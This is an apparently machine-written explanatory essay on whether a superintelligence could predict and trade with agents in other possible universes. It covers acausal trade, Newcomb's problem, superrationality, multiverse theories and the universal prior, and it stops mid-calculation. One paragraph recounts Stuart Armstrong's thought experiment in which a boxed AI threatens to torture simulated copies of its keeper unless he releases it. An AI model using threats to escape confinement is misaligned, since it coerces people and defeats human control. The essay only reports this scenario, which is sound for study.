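# Can a superintelligence predict the choices of agents in other possible universes?

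## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Some writers in the field think that a very capable reasoner could work out which agents exist in universes it can never contact, and what those agents will choose. It could then act on that knowledge, for instance by doing a distant agent a favour and expecting one in return. The most explicit statement of this claim is *The Hour I First Believed*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander (2018). Alexander published it on April Fools' Day as open speculation, so it shouldn't be held to the standard of a journal paper. But it sets out the whole argument in one place, and most of the steps come from writers who meant them seriously.

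Alexander starts from a picture of reality that goes back to the physicist Max Tegmark, in which a universe is a mathematical object consisting of starting conditions and rules for how they evolve. Every logically coherent object of this kind exists, and simple ones exist "more" than complicated ones, in a sense that Alexander leaves open. In each universe, life arises, builds a technological civilisation and creates a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human one, which takes control of that universe. A superintelligence cannot interact with other universes, but Alexander writes that it can "model their contents from first principles". With enough computing power, it could go through the simplest universes and determine exactly what each contains at every moment.

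Superintelligences that can predict one another could also bargain. Suppose that one wants to protect sentient beings and another, in a different universe, wants as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maker spares a small civilisation in its own universe, and in exchange the protector turns an uninhabited star into paperclips. Since countless deals of this sort would be cumbersome, Alexander expects superintelligences to join a general pact in which each replaces its own values with an average of everybody's. He also uses counterfactual mugging, a puzzle about giving something up now for the sake of a situation that could have happened but did not, to suggest that strong members would treat weak ones generously. The pact would then maximise the total utility of all its members. Utilitarians regard maximising total utility as the moral law, and so the essay arrives at something like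 God. If superintelligences cannot model one another across universes, there is no pact, and the argument for this conclusion fails.

### Prisoners, boxes and predictors

The bargaining draws on two thought experiments. The first is the prisoner's dilemma, which Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation discovered in 1950 and Albert Tucker named, according to *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1983). Two players each secretly choose to cooperate or defect. In one of Hofstadter's versions, they get $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does ($5 instead of $3, or $1 instead of nothing), so two players who reason this way get $1 each when they could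 have had $3. In the one-shot version they play only once, so neither can build a reputation or retaliate later.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent faces a psychological twin in a separate room and knows that the twin reasons exactly as she does. Mutual cooperation pays each of them $1,000,000 and mutual defection $1,000. A lone defector would get $1,001,000, but perfect twins always make the same choice. Her choice still has no effect on the twin, and decision theorists disagree about whether she should cooperate anyway.

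In Newcomb's problem, a predictor takes the twin's place. William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first philosophical analysis of it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before the player chooses, the predictor forecasts the choice and puts the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicts that the player will take that box alone. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

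If the player treats her choice as evidence about the forecast, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. With these stakes, this reasoning favours one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. If she reasons instead that the million is already there or already absent, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more either way. Philosophers disagree about which choice is right. In a 2020 survey of the profession, 39.0% favoured taking two boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

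Three theories give the competing answers. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, so it defects against the twin and takes both boxes. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about how things are, so it cooperates and takes one box. Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or models that procedure, so it also cooperates and takes one box.

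### Agents who cannot meet

Two agents are causally isolated when neither can affect the other. They might live in regions of space too far apart for light ever to travel between them, or in universes with no spatial relation to each other. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) uses "multiverse" for any reality large enough to contain such disconnected parts, whatever their structure, and this broad usage is convenient.

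The philosopher John Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, described how choices might match without one causing the other. Leslie imagines a deterministic universe with two mirror-image halves, where a double in the other half does whatever he does. If he throws a stone at a bird, his double throws one too. The double's own arm causes the second throw, but Leslie can ensure that it happens by throwing his own stone. He calls this "quasi-causing" and thinks it is as good as real causation for getting things done. He extends the point to crude replicas that match their original only somewhat better than chance. Leslie's two halves do interact, since he can see his double and bump into him. Without that interaction, the double would be a distant agent.

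Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot interact, each of whom acts on its prediction of the other. Alexander explains it with two players of the prisoner's dilemma who sit in separate rooms, each with a supercomputer that perfectly simulates the other's brain. When one player thinks of a deal, the other learns of it from the simulation. The first player then checks his own simulation to see whether the other accepts. If each finds that the other would accept and keep to the deal, both cooperate without exchanging messages or needing to trust each other.

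In the story, however, somebody must have scanned both brains and handed over the results, which is a large advantage. Newcomb's predictor has a similar one, because it has had some chance to study the player. Leslie imagines a professor predicting him with a computer replica, but doubts that anybody could obtain a sufficiently exact one, because a fine enough scan of the brain would probably destroy it. A predictor can't scan an agent in another universe at all. It has to derive the agent from general principles, and neither the prisoner's dilemma nor Newcomb's problem shows that this is possible.

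Treutlein's subject is evidential cooperation in large worlds, which does not require agents to simulate each other. He argues that a big enough multiverse probably contains agents much like humans, so a human's decision to cooperate is evidence that those agents cooperate too. Treutlein uses "acausal trade" only for cooperation through mutual simulation, but the broader definition, which requires only that each party predicts the other, covers both.

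Another idea is self-locating uncertainty, which an agent has when it cannot tell which of several indistinguishable observers it is, for instance an original or a simulation. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, applied this to humans. Suppose that human-level civilisations run an average of k detailed simulations of their own history, each with about as many inhabitants as the history itself. The share of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is then k/(k + 1), or about 99% if k is 100. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisation reaches the stage at which it could run such simulations, almost none that reaches it wants to, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in one. A person who knows what share of people with experiences like hers live in simulations, but has no evidence about her own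 case, should assign the same probability to living in one herself.

This matters for prediction because a predictor that simulates a chooser in enough detail may create a second chooser, who cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation. Alexander borrows a sinister version of this from the researcher Stuart Armstrong. An AI locked in a box runs a million conscious copies of its keeper, threatens to torture them unless the keeper lets it out, and then asks him how sure he is that he is the original. Alexander also ends the essay unsure whether humans live in a real universe or in one of the superentity's simulations.

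### How the idea grew

Hofstadter could not accept that two intelligent people should end up with $1 each by both defecting in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In a June 1983 column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985), he argued that if reasoning alone dictates an answer, every ideal reasoner in the same position must reach the same one, just as two schoolchildren at opposite ends of a country both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. This rules out outcomes in which some cooperate and others defect. Only universal cooperation and universal defection remain, and everyone prefers universal cooperation. He called thinkers superrational when they take into account that the others are thinkers of the same kind, who in turn take this into account, and so on.

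Hofstadter also tested the theory by writing to twenty friends and asking each for a single choice, which would count against all nineteen others. Each would have received $57 if everyone had cooperated and $19 if everyone had defected. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, and the six cooperators got $15 each. The result casts doubt on the idea that intelligence by itself will bring agents to the same conclusion, though it does not refute the theory, which concerns ideal reasoners who know one another to be ideal. The friends were clever, and Hofstadter had told them in writing that they were all about equally bright. Even so, several cooperators gave reasons unrelated to his argument, including one who did not want to appear in an international journal as a defector.

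Gary Drescher generalized this idea in his 2006 book *Good and Real*. He holds that an action can be a means to an end without causing it, through what he calls a subjunctive means-end relation. It can therefore be rational, he argues, to act for the sake of something already settled. He then derives an ethics of enlightened self-interest from the prisoner's dilemma. Naturalism.org's review of the book is admiring, but the reviewer did not find the relation intuitive on a first reading. All such arguments depend on the thesis that a machine in a deterministic universe can still make choices, which Drescher defended in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*.

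Hofstadter's friends knew that the others existed. The idea of cooperating with agents in other possible worlds came from online discussion, much of it on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Dai (2008) had observed in *trade or merge?*, posted to an earlier mailing list, that two AIs who want to cooperate might do better to merge into a third than to trade, since merging avoids bargaining and enforcement. On LessWrong a commenter combined trade between possible worlds with cooperation between agents who know each other's source code, and asked whether it did not follow that all sufficiently intelligent agents "should do a global trade and adopt a single set of preferences" (quoted in Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*). Alexander's pact is essentially this suggestion with the addition of a God.

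Alexander had already used part of this idea in fiction. In *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, which he reposted in 2017, about five years after writing it, a new superintelligence assumes that an older and stronger one must exist somewhere, simulates it, and negotiates a surrender with the simulation. One of the terms offered is a "values handshake", in which two minds adopt the average of their value systems. Unlike the superintelligences in the 2018 essay, which never meet, these two share a universe and expect to meet, so breaking a promise could have consequences.

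There are also more academic versions. *Hail Mary, value porosity, and utility diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) explores giving an AI goals that would lead it to defer to hypothetical superintelligences elsewhere in the multiverse. To do this, the AI would need to have some idea of what they would tell it to do. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) suggests that there may be norms based on the preferences or agreements of a "cosmic host", and that humans have moral and prudential reasons to build superintelligence that conforms to those norms.

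### Six premises

Without the story and the theology, the argument comes to this.

1. **Other universes exist, or ought to count.** Alexander assumes Tegmark's multiverse, in which every coherent mathematical structure is real. A more cautious version asks only that an agent give such universes some probability and care what happens in them.

2. **Their contents can be derived by reasoning.** No observation of them is available, so the predictor must get from general principles to particular worlds. Alexander's guide is simplicity, an idea that the universal prior makes precise by giving short programs more weight than long ones.

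3. **The computation is affordable.** Bostrom's estimates are encouraging only at first sight. His simulators need to satisfy the inhabitants, so they can leave out most microscopic detail and fill it in when somebody looks. A predictor has to get the answer right.

4. **The relevant agents can be found among all the possible ones.** On LessWrong one participant worried about a combinatorial explosion of potential trading partners. Another replied that an agent could deal with them "in bulk", without knowing exactly whom it was trading with, but later stopped believing that global acausal trade was probably feasible, while still thinking it possible in theory.

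5. **Agents who predict each other reach a consistent result.** If each waits to see what the other does, neither prediction may ever finish. Martin Gardner, one of the twenty who had Hofstadter's letter, complained of an "endless whirlpool" of anticipated anticipations, and defected.

6. **Such a prediction gives a reason to act.** Agents who use CDT will not cooperate with anyone to whom they have no causal connection, as Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory*, points out, and it would be foolish to cooperate with them, since they would not return the favour.

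The premises can fail separately. A causal decision theorist could grant everything about the multiverse, the computing and the mutual prediction, and still find the result interesting but useless for deciding what to do. Someone who would readily cooperate with a twin may doubt that a twin in another universe can ever be identified. According to the commentary on Issawiki, an AI that begins with causal decision theory will not necessarily rewrite itself into one that trades acausally, so some universes might stay outside any pact however intelligent their ruling AIs became. A universe may also have several competing AIs rather than a single ruler to bargain with.

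### Rough knowledge and exact knowledge

How strong the premises must be depends on what the predictor is supposed to learn. In the weak version of the claim, it learns roughly what kinds of distant agents there are, in what proportions, and how each kind tends to choose. In the strong version, it learns what a particular distant agent will choose.

Hofstadter's replies show that a group's overall split can be easier to predict than its members' individual choices. His first seven telephone calls found five defectors and two cooperators, which projects to about fourteen and six among all twenty players, and that was the final tally. Scott Buresh, one of the players, had no early results to use. He found that he was inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and guessed that six or seven of the twenty would cooperate. His guess was good, but it could have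 been luck. Hofstadter knew the players personally, yet he did worse at predicting individuals. He expected Dorothy Denning to cooperate and her husband Peter to defect, but she defected and he cooperated. A third friend, whom he considered a certain defector, also cooperated. Buresh's method of looking inward and assuming that one is typical is among the few available to someone who cannot observe the agents in question, though Buresh at least knew that he was guessing about other humans.

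Treutlein's model shows what an agent could do with rough knowledge alone. He sorts agents into types, where a type covers both an agent's values and its circumstances. Writing p(t′ | t) for the probability that an agent of type t gives to any other agent's being of type t′, and assuming that the contributions of different agents simply add up, he gets

expected utility for type t = (what the agent provides for itself) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × (what an agent of type t′ provides for type t),

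where n is the number of agents and the sum runs over all types. No individual appears in the second term. When n is large that term swamps the first, so nearly everything depends on beliefs about which types are out there. An agent certain that all the others share its type has nobody to trade with, and a type to which it gives no probability cannot benefit it. In between, doubt is expensive. In one of Treutlein's examples, with two types and returns that grow as the square root of the resources spent, the gains from trade fall roughly with the square of the belief in the other type. With logarithmic returns they fall more slowly.

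In his essay, Alexander switches between the two conclusions without acknowledging it. When he introduces the modelling, he says that superintelligences determine exactly what is in a foreign universe at each moment of its history. But when he describes the pact, he says only that they calculate "the most likely distribution of superintelligences in foreign universes", which is a weaker claim.

The distinction also affects how serious a published objection is. Heinen (2022) argues in *Universes Out of Sync* that the slightest inaccuracy would put a simulated universe out of step with the real one, that the gap would widen over time, and that the simulating AI could never detect it because it cannot observe the real universe. This is a serious problem for predicting what one particular agent will do, unless the AI has the resources to compute the simulation exactly, since an exact calculation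 would not drift. It is much less of a problem for estimating how agents of some type usually behave, because such an estimate does not follow any single history.

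## What kinds of possible universe could be known by reasoning alone

Any estimate of how distant agents behave is about some population of agents, and theories of the multiverse disagree about what that population is. Tegmark distinguishes four levels of multiverse: regions of our own space too far away to see, cosmic domains where the constants of nature differ, branches of the quantum wave function, and all mathematical structures. The philosopher David Lewis defended a different view, that other possible worlds are as real as our own. A predictor might also reason about possible agents without believing that they exist. These options differ in how much they assume about physics and in what a mind confined to one universe could learn about the rest.

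### Universes that physics might imply

The most modest kind of multiverse is a very large space. If space is infinite, matter fills it roughly evenly, and the starting arrangement of matter varied at random from place to place, then every arrangement of particles in a region the size of the observable universe recurs somewhere, because such a region has room for only a finite number of distinguishable arrangements. Tegmark estimated in *Scientific American* in 2003 that a reader's nearest exact copy lives about 10^(10^28) metres away.

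Distant regions have the same laws and constants as our own. A predictor that has worked out how often planets form, life begins and civilisations survive can apply the same rates to regions it will never see. It can also describe an agent in full detail, calculate what that agent would choose, and be confident that such an agent exists somewhere. But it can't tell what is happening in a particular region, because that depends on how matter was first arranged there.

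Tegmark's second level depends on more assumptions about physics. Many cosmologists think that the early universe went through inflation, a burst of extremely rapid expansion. In some models inflation never stops everywhere at once, and separate bubbles keep forming, each of which becomes a domain like ours. If the underlying theory also allows many stable configurations, as string theory may, then constants such as the mass of the electron can differ from bubble to bubble. In that case distant agents exist, but a predictor would need the underlying theory to find them. It would then have to work out chemistry and biology for constants it has never observed. An endlessly inflating space also contains infinitely many bubbles of every kind, so the fraction of any one kind depends on the order in which they are counted. Cosmologists call this the measure problem and have not agreed on a solution.

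The third level comes from Hugh Everett, who proposed in 1957 that every possible outcome of a quantum measurement occurs, each in its own branch. A predictor may know agents in some other branches very well. Suppose it measures an electron with an 80% chance of being found "spin up" and a 20% chance of "spin down", and sees up. If Everett is right, a branch with weight 0.2 contains a version of the predictor that saw down. The two versions had the same memories, values and habits of reasoning until the measurement, so the predictor hardly needs to simulate the other one to predict its choices. But agents in branches that separated before life began are as foreign to the predictor as agents in remote space.

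Quantum theory also gives each branch a weight, though philosophers dispute why these weights should guide anyone's expectations if every outcome happens. All of this assumes that nothing removes the other branches. In theories where the wave function physically collapses, the collapse removes them, and the version that saw down does not exist.

The predictor extrapolates to far regions, bubbles and branches from physics it has measured locally, so it is not relying on reasoning alone. A mind that had never observed anything would not know which of these theories to use.

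### Universes that need no support from physics

Alexander's essay relies on Tegmark's fourth level, where every coherent mathematical structure is real. One such structure is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, in which square cells on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules. Some patterns on the grid work as computers, so a large enough grid could contain a program that reasons and makes choices. In Tegmark's view, that grid is as real as our galaxy, even if nobody ever draws it. To learn what the program chooses, a predictor needs the rules, the starting pattern and enough computing power, so it can model this universe "from first principles", as Alexander puts it.

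Lewis argued for other worlds on different grounds. In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986) he held that every way a world could be is a way that some world is. His worlds are as concrete as ours, no space, time or causation connects them, and "actual" means only "in this world", much as "here" means "in this place". He believed in them because they help to explain what necessity and possibility are, so his view doesn't depend on physics. A predictor would know about their inhabitants from a principle of recombination, which says that pieces of different worlds can be put together in any arrangement to describe another one. For example, some world matches ours until next Tuesday, when every stone floats away. It's easy to know that this world exists, since that follows from the mere possibility of floating stones, but the knowledge is useless because it gives nobody a reason to expect stones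 to float.

Most philosophers think that merely possible worlds are not real in Lewis's sense, and many treat them as something like complete and consistent descriptions. A predictor can still work out what an agent fitting such a description would choose, even though no such agent exists, just as a programmer can work out what move a chess program that has never been run would make. The use of this knowledge is less clear, because an unreal agent can't benefit from a favour or return one. It could matter to an updateless reasoner, whose policy takes account of situations that turned out not to arise, but whether anyone should reason that way is a question for decision theory.

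Under the cautious version of the first premise, a predictor doesn't have to settle which of these views is true. If it is 70% sure that there is only one universe, it can still act on the 30% chance that there are others, provided it has some idea of what they would contain.

### Why a list of universes is not enough

Suppose that a predictor accepts Tegmark's fourth level, or Lewis's worlds, and somehow lists everything. For every agent on the list who keeps a bargain, there is another with the same past who breaks it at the last moment. The predictor cannot work out which behaviour to expect from a list that includes every possible behaviour. It also cannot treat all the entries as equally likely, because there are infinitely many of them. Their probabilities would add up to more than one if each had the same positive probability, and to zero if each had a probability of zero.

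Lewis faced a version of this problem in explaining why we should expect the next stone to fall if countless worlds match ours so far and then become disorderly. Part of his answer was that infinitely many matching worlds also stay orderly, so counting gives no reason to think the disorderly ones predominate. This may protect our ordinary expectations, but it doesn't give a predictor probabilities for the different continuations.

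The philosopher Nevin Climenhaga raises a related objection in *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe*, a collection of readers' responses on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He argues that if Tegmark's theory were true, most observers would be Boltzmann brains, minds that form by chance out of disorder, with false memories, and usually vanish at once. If so, the typical distant agent doesn't last long enough to carry out its side of a deal. Avoiding this result requires giving orderly universes more weight than disorderly ones. Alexander assumes such a weighting when he says that simple universes exist "more", but he needs a rule for how much more.

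### Weighting universes by the length of their programs

The best-known rule is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. It starts with a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Call the machine U and imagine feeding it random bits from a fair coin. The chance that the coin happens to produce a particular program p, which is ℓ(p) bits long, is 2^(−ℓ(p)), and this is the program's weight. The prior probability of some data x is the total weight of all the programs that produce it:

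M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), where the sum runs over every program p that makes U print an output beginning with x.

Each program in the sum ends at the last bit that U has to read, so no program is the beginning of another and the total cannot exceed one.

A predictor applies the formula to the multiverse by treating each program as a universe, with its laws and starting conditions written in code. Suppose the shortest program for one universe has 100 bits and the shortest for another has 110. The first universe then has 2^(−100) ÷ 2^(−110) = 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight of the second. A large group of complicated universes can still outweigh a simple one. If 1,024 different universes need 110 bits each, together they weigh as much as the 100-bit universe.

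The rule also gives very little weight to a universe where an agent breaks a bargain because the laws make an exception at the last moment. A program for that universe has to state when the exception occurs and what happens instead. If this takes 200 extra bits, the universe has a weight of 2^(−200), or about 6 × 10^(−61), relative to the one where the laws hold throughout, and a predictor can safely ignore it. A predictor can't ignore an agent who breaks bargains because of its character on the same grounds, since that agent's universe may be just as simple as an honest agent's. The rule doesn't count running time, so a universe whose first inhabitants appear after an immense number of steps loses no weight for that, however much computation a predictor would need to run it.

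Any way of spreading probability over all programs must eventually give long programs very little. At most 1,000 programs can each have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, at most a million can each have a probability of one in a million or more, and so on. Since there are infinitely many programs but only finitely many of any given length, all programs beyond some length must fall below any such threshold. This argument is sound, but it doesn't fully justify the universal prior. Probability could still rise with length over the first trillion programs before it began to fall, and the argument gives no special reason to halve the weight with each added bit. The halving comes from assuming that a fair coin flip picks each bit, which is a natural choice but not one the argument requires.

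Using the prior for universes that nobody can observe raises a deeper difficulty. Solomonoff designed it to predict a stream of observations, and no observation can distinguish between programs that always give the same predictions, however different the realities they describe. One program might compute our physics directly. Another might run the Game of Life until patterns on the grid simulate our physics, and then print exactly the same observations. If the second program were shorter, the prior would give it more weight, and its forecasts would be just as good. Accurate forecasts of what an agent will see therefore do not guarantee accuracy about what it cannot see, which is all that matters for predicting distant agents.

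### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever, but someone could design a language in which the second program is shorter. After seeing ten zeros, a predictor that favors shorter programs would predict another zero if it used Python and a one if it used the contrived language.

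Defenders of the universal prior reply that the difference has a limit. Any universal machine can imitate any other, given a suitable translation program. If that program is c bits long, a universe's description is at most c bits longer on the first machine than on the second, so its weight is smaller by a factor of at most 2^c. But with a 200-bit translation program, that factor could be as large as 1.6 × 10^60, which is more than enough to reverse the 1,024-fold advantage in the example.

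Their other reply is that the forecasts of two predictors with different machines almost surely converge as both see more of the same data. This is a reasonable defence of the prior as a tool for ordinary science, although it doesn't establish how soon the forecasts will converge. It helps much less with distant universes, because no data arrive from them. A predictor can learn a great deal about its own universe without changing the weights that its choice of machine gave to all the others.

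Perhaps observation could help indirectly. The known laws of physics seem like they might fit into a fairly short program in an everyday programming language. A predictor could treat its own universe as a random draw from the multiverse and favour machines on which that universe is simple. But it has only one draw, and a great many machines would fit. A superintelligence under different laws could use the same method and choose a different machine. The two might then disagree about which agents are common, which affects whether they can trade. In Treutlein's model, if others assign almost no probability to a type of agent, that type can expect almost nothing from them.

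Simplicity might be objective, in which case all sufficiently intelligent minds would settle on roughly the same machines. But it is hard to say which machines those are. If a machine counts as simple when another machine can imitate it with a short program, we then have to ask whether that other machine is simple, and so on without end. That leaves only the intuition, which many people share, that some machines are natural and others contrived. This intuition might reflect how human brains evolved to process information in this universe.

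Other people accept that the choice of machine is arbitrary and treat the weights as a matter of values. On this view, calling a universe simple means that one cares more about what happens in it. Predictors with different machines then no longer contradict each other, because they differ only in what they care about. But the weights can no longer support a forecast, because how much a predictor cares about a universe is no evidence of how many cooperative agents live there.

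### Universes and calculations beyond any computer

The universal prior considers only what a program can produce. It therefore gives no weight to universes whose laws no computer could carry out, and a predictor that relies on it rules them out before seeing any evidence. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, a mailing-list discussion of the universal prior, one participant worries that an AI programmed with it would be "forever stuck" denying uncomputable phenomena whatever it observed. Another replies that even Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is powerful enough to establish that uncomputable things exist. But an AI could prove theorems about uncomputable objects and still give no probability to living among them. A more modest policy is to use the prior only for whatever share of belief one gives to computable universes, but that provides no way to divide the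 remaining belief among the others.

The prior is uncomputable. To find its value for some data, a predictor would have to know which programs print that data. Some programs run for a very long time before they print anything, others run forever without printing anything, and no general method can tell the two apart. A real predictor has to stop searching and use the programs it has found. It can approximate the prior more closely by searching longer, and Solomonoff regarded the exact prior as a gold standard that practical methods should approach.

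The approximations lose the guaranteed convergence that was supposed to make the choice of machine harmless. The reason goes back to an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Given any computable method of forecasting the next bit of a sequence, a computer can generate a sequence by repeatedly running the method and writing down the opposite of the bit it rates more likely. The method never does better on this sequence than random guessing, and it gives the complete sequence a probability of zero.

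Every computable method rules out some computable universes in this way, and two methods can rule out different ones. When one method allows for a universe that the other rules out, no theorem guarantees that shared evidence will bring them into agreement. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart showed in 2018 that the first method must even give some probability to the same evidence driving the two towards complete disagreement. If all approximations were required to rule out the same universes, they would agree only because they had excluded certain computable universes in advance, and the universal prior was meant to exclude none. A defender might answer that a superintelligence's real beliefs follow the exact prior, and that it uses the approximation only to calculate. But a physical machine can act only on what it has managed to compute, so it is hard to see what would make this true.

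For the question of distant agents, I would not put the blind spots on a level with the choice of machine.

A blind-spot sequence is built to defeat one method, and a predictor might never have reason to care about a universe that produces such a sequence. But the choice of machine affects the weight of every universe, including ordinary ones.

### Starting from experience instead of universes

The same mathematics can support a different picture of reality. In *Algorithmic idealism*, the physicist Markus Müller (2024) argues that physics should begin by asking what an agent ought to expect to experience next, instead of what the world contains. He imagines a dying patient who has paid to be scanned and run as a computer simulation. The patient asks his doctor whether he will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor replies that there is a human being now and a computer running a simulation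 later, and that there is nothing else to know. Müller thinks the patient's question is real, although no outside test could answer it. Repeating the procedure on thousands of people wouldn't help, because every simulated person would report having woken up.

Müller also draws on a quantum thought experiment by Bong and colleagues with four observers, two of whom treat the other two as part of the system they measure. If the experiment gives certain results, no single probability distribution can describe what all four see unless physicists give up a principle such as locality. Müller concludes that an agent cannot always work out what to expect by first listing the facts about the world.

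*Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), a revised version of the paper, describes the approach as assuming that universal induction (prediction with the tools of algorithmic information theory) would work in every situation, including those that only one observer can check. It follows that agents will typically seem to live in an external world with simple, probabilistic laws, and that nobody should bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many there are. That would answer part of Climenhaga's objection, since an agent's expectations would no longer depend on counting observers.

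Müller argues that we should trust the theory in exotic situations because it gets ordinary ones right and extends the scientific method in the simplest way. Predicting distant agents would require extending that method further. If the patient wakes up in the simulation, he at least has the experience the theory told him to expect, but the predictor never has any experience that bears on whether a distant agent acted as forecast. And if experience is fundamental and worlds are only a convenient description of it, it's unclear what the true distribution of agents across universes would be.

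### Whether a superintelligence could dismiss the multiverse

Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, works on algorithmic probability but doubts that the mathematical multiverse is real. In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, a 2025 post about updateless decision theories, he suspects that people who believe in the multiverse are committing the mind projection fallacy, which means mistaking a feature of one's own reasoning for a feature of the world. He thinks agents consider collections of computable universes because doing so helps them succeed in the real one. He also doubts that any practical agent could form preferences about all of mathematics, and expects that agents who did would lose out to rivals who cared only about their own universe.

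A commenter replied that nobody can confidently rule out that the mathematical multiverse exists or that we ought to care about it, so a decision theory has to take it into account. The commenter added that a whole collection can be simpler than its members. A short program can run every possible program, a few steps of each at a time, so "all computable universes" has a shorter description than almost any one of them.

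Wyeth had two answers. The first was that the argument is circular, because the collection looks simple only to someone who already measures simplicity by programs for a universal machine. The second was that the collection no longer gives a shorter description once an observer has to specify where in it they are. With invented figures, if the program for everything takes 50 bits and the program for our universe takes 300, picking our universe out of everything takes roughly another 300 bits, so the full description is no shorter. The commenter responded that any measure of simplicity would favour large collections unless it deliberately penalised size, and that the universe we can see already looks too large for such a penalty.

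They also disagreed about the evidence from physics. The commenter asked why, if there is only one universe, its constants seem finely tuned for intelligent life. Wyeth doubted that physicists can know which constants would rule out life, and suggested that the constants may seem adjustable only because nobody has found the theory that determines them. He pointed out that our best computable theory of physics is known to be wrong or incomplete, so nobody has shown that our universe is computable. The commenter saw nothing in nature that looks uncomputable, but Wyeth answered that an uncomputable process might look to us just like random coin flips.

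Wyeth thought that a superintelligence could probably settle whether the multiverse hypothesis is true, mostly by reasoning from evidence that humans already have. Experiments might help by eliminating the simplest programs that could be our universe, though some short programs would take too long to run to be tested this way. The commenter couldn't see how even a superintelligence would refute hypotheses that are consistent and not especially contrived. Wyeth gave the multiverse hypothesis a probability of about 33%, and assigned most of the remaining 67% to its being a mistake that a superintelligence would recognize. He later said that the discussion had moved him slightly towards the other side.

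The sceptic grants a one-in-three chance, which is more than enough for the cautious version of the first premise. His objections weaken the second premise more. Even if the multiverse is real, a rule that predicts observations well may not accurately list the universes that exist, and no argument in the exchange shows that it does.

Another participant suggested that the inventory might be short. Our universe has a richer mathematical structure than one would expect of a typical program, with continuous space and time, quantum mechanics and elaborate symmetries. Perhaps life can arise only in such structures, or arises far more easily in them. In the extreme case, it might be possible to prove from pure mathematics that any inhabited universe must look like ours to its inhabitants, and a predictor could then learn about distant agents by studying its neighbours. Nobody has such a proof,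 and it could only cover how universes appear from the inside, since a computer in a very different universe could simulate our physics.

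## Simulation and the other ways to predict a choice

Once a predictor has decided which universes to take seriously and has found an agent in one of them, it still has to work out what that agent will choose. It could simulate the agent's universe exactly, but it could also use a coarse model of the agent, a proof from the agent's code, or an inference from the predictor's own choice, none of which requires running a universe. People who discuss the question usually imagine an exact simulation. Alexander's superintelligences simulate whole universes, and Heinen tries to refute him by showing that such simulations can't predict what agents will choose.

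### Four methods

An exact simulation goes through every step that leads to the choice. For a program on a Game of Life grid, that means applying the rules to the starting pattern until the program acts. The predictor doesn't have to understand the program. If it knows the agent's code and everything the agent has observed, it can run the agent without simulating its surroundings.

A coarse model keeps only the features that matter most to the choice. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a program he wrote to guess the next letter as a person types G and H in any order. It only checks what the user has typed after similar strings before, yet it was regularly right about 70% of the time, because people are bad at being random. A predictor would have no record of a distant agent's earlier choices, so it would have to derive its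 model from theory (for example, from how evolution tends to shape social animals) or fit it to agents that it had simulated exactly.

A predictor can sometimes prove what an agent's code must output without running it. For example, a program might spend a trillion years on a calculation and then cooperate whatever the result. Anyone who reads the code can see immediately that the program will cooperate, provided the calculation ends. This method requires the complete code, and it won't always work, because no general procedure can determine how every program behaves. Programs that read each other's code can use such proofs to cooperate, though predictions that depend on each other raise further problems.

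In superrational reasoning, the predictor works out what it will do and infers that similar reasoners will do the same. The predictor needs grounds for thinking that it and the other agent reason alike about the same kind of problem, but it doesn't need the other agent's code or a model of that agent. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) contrasts this with the Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, where each player looks for her best reply while holding the other's strategy fixed. Players who reason identically can't hold each other's strategies fixed, because any change in one player's conclusion comes with the same change in the other's.

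The boundaries between these methods are not sharp. David Lewis pointed out in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that bits in a computer, beads on an abacus or marks on paper could replicate a person's decision, and that even a poor replica may be somewhat useful for prediction.

### How accurate a prediction has to be

Suppose that two distant agents face a prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and its victim 0. One agent's partner predicts her choice and cooperates exactly when it predicts that she will. Whichever option she takes, the prediction is right with probability p. Her expected payoffs, given each choice, are

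if she cooperates: 3p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p

if she defects: 1 × p + 4 × (1 − p) = 4 − 3p

Cooperating has the higher expectation when 3p is greater than 4 − 3p, so when p exceeds 2/3. (An agent who uses CDT doesn't count such evidence as a reason to cooperate.)

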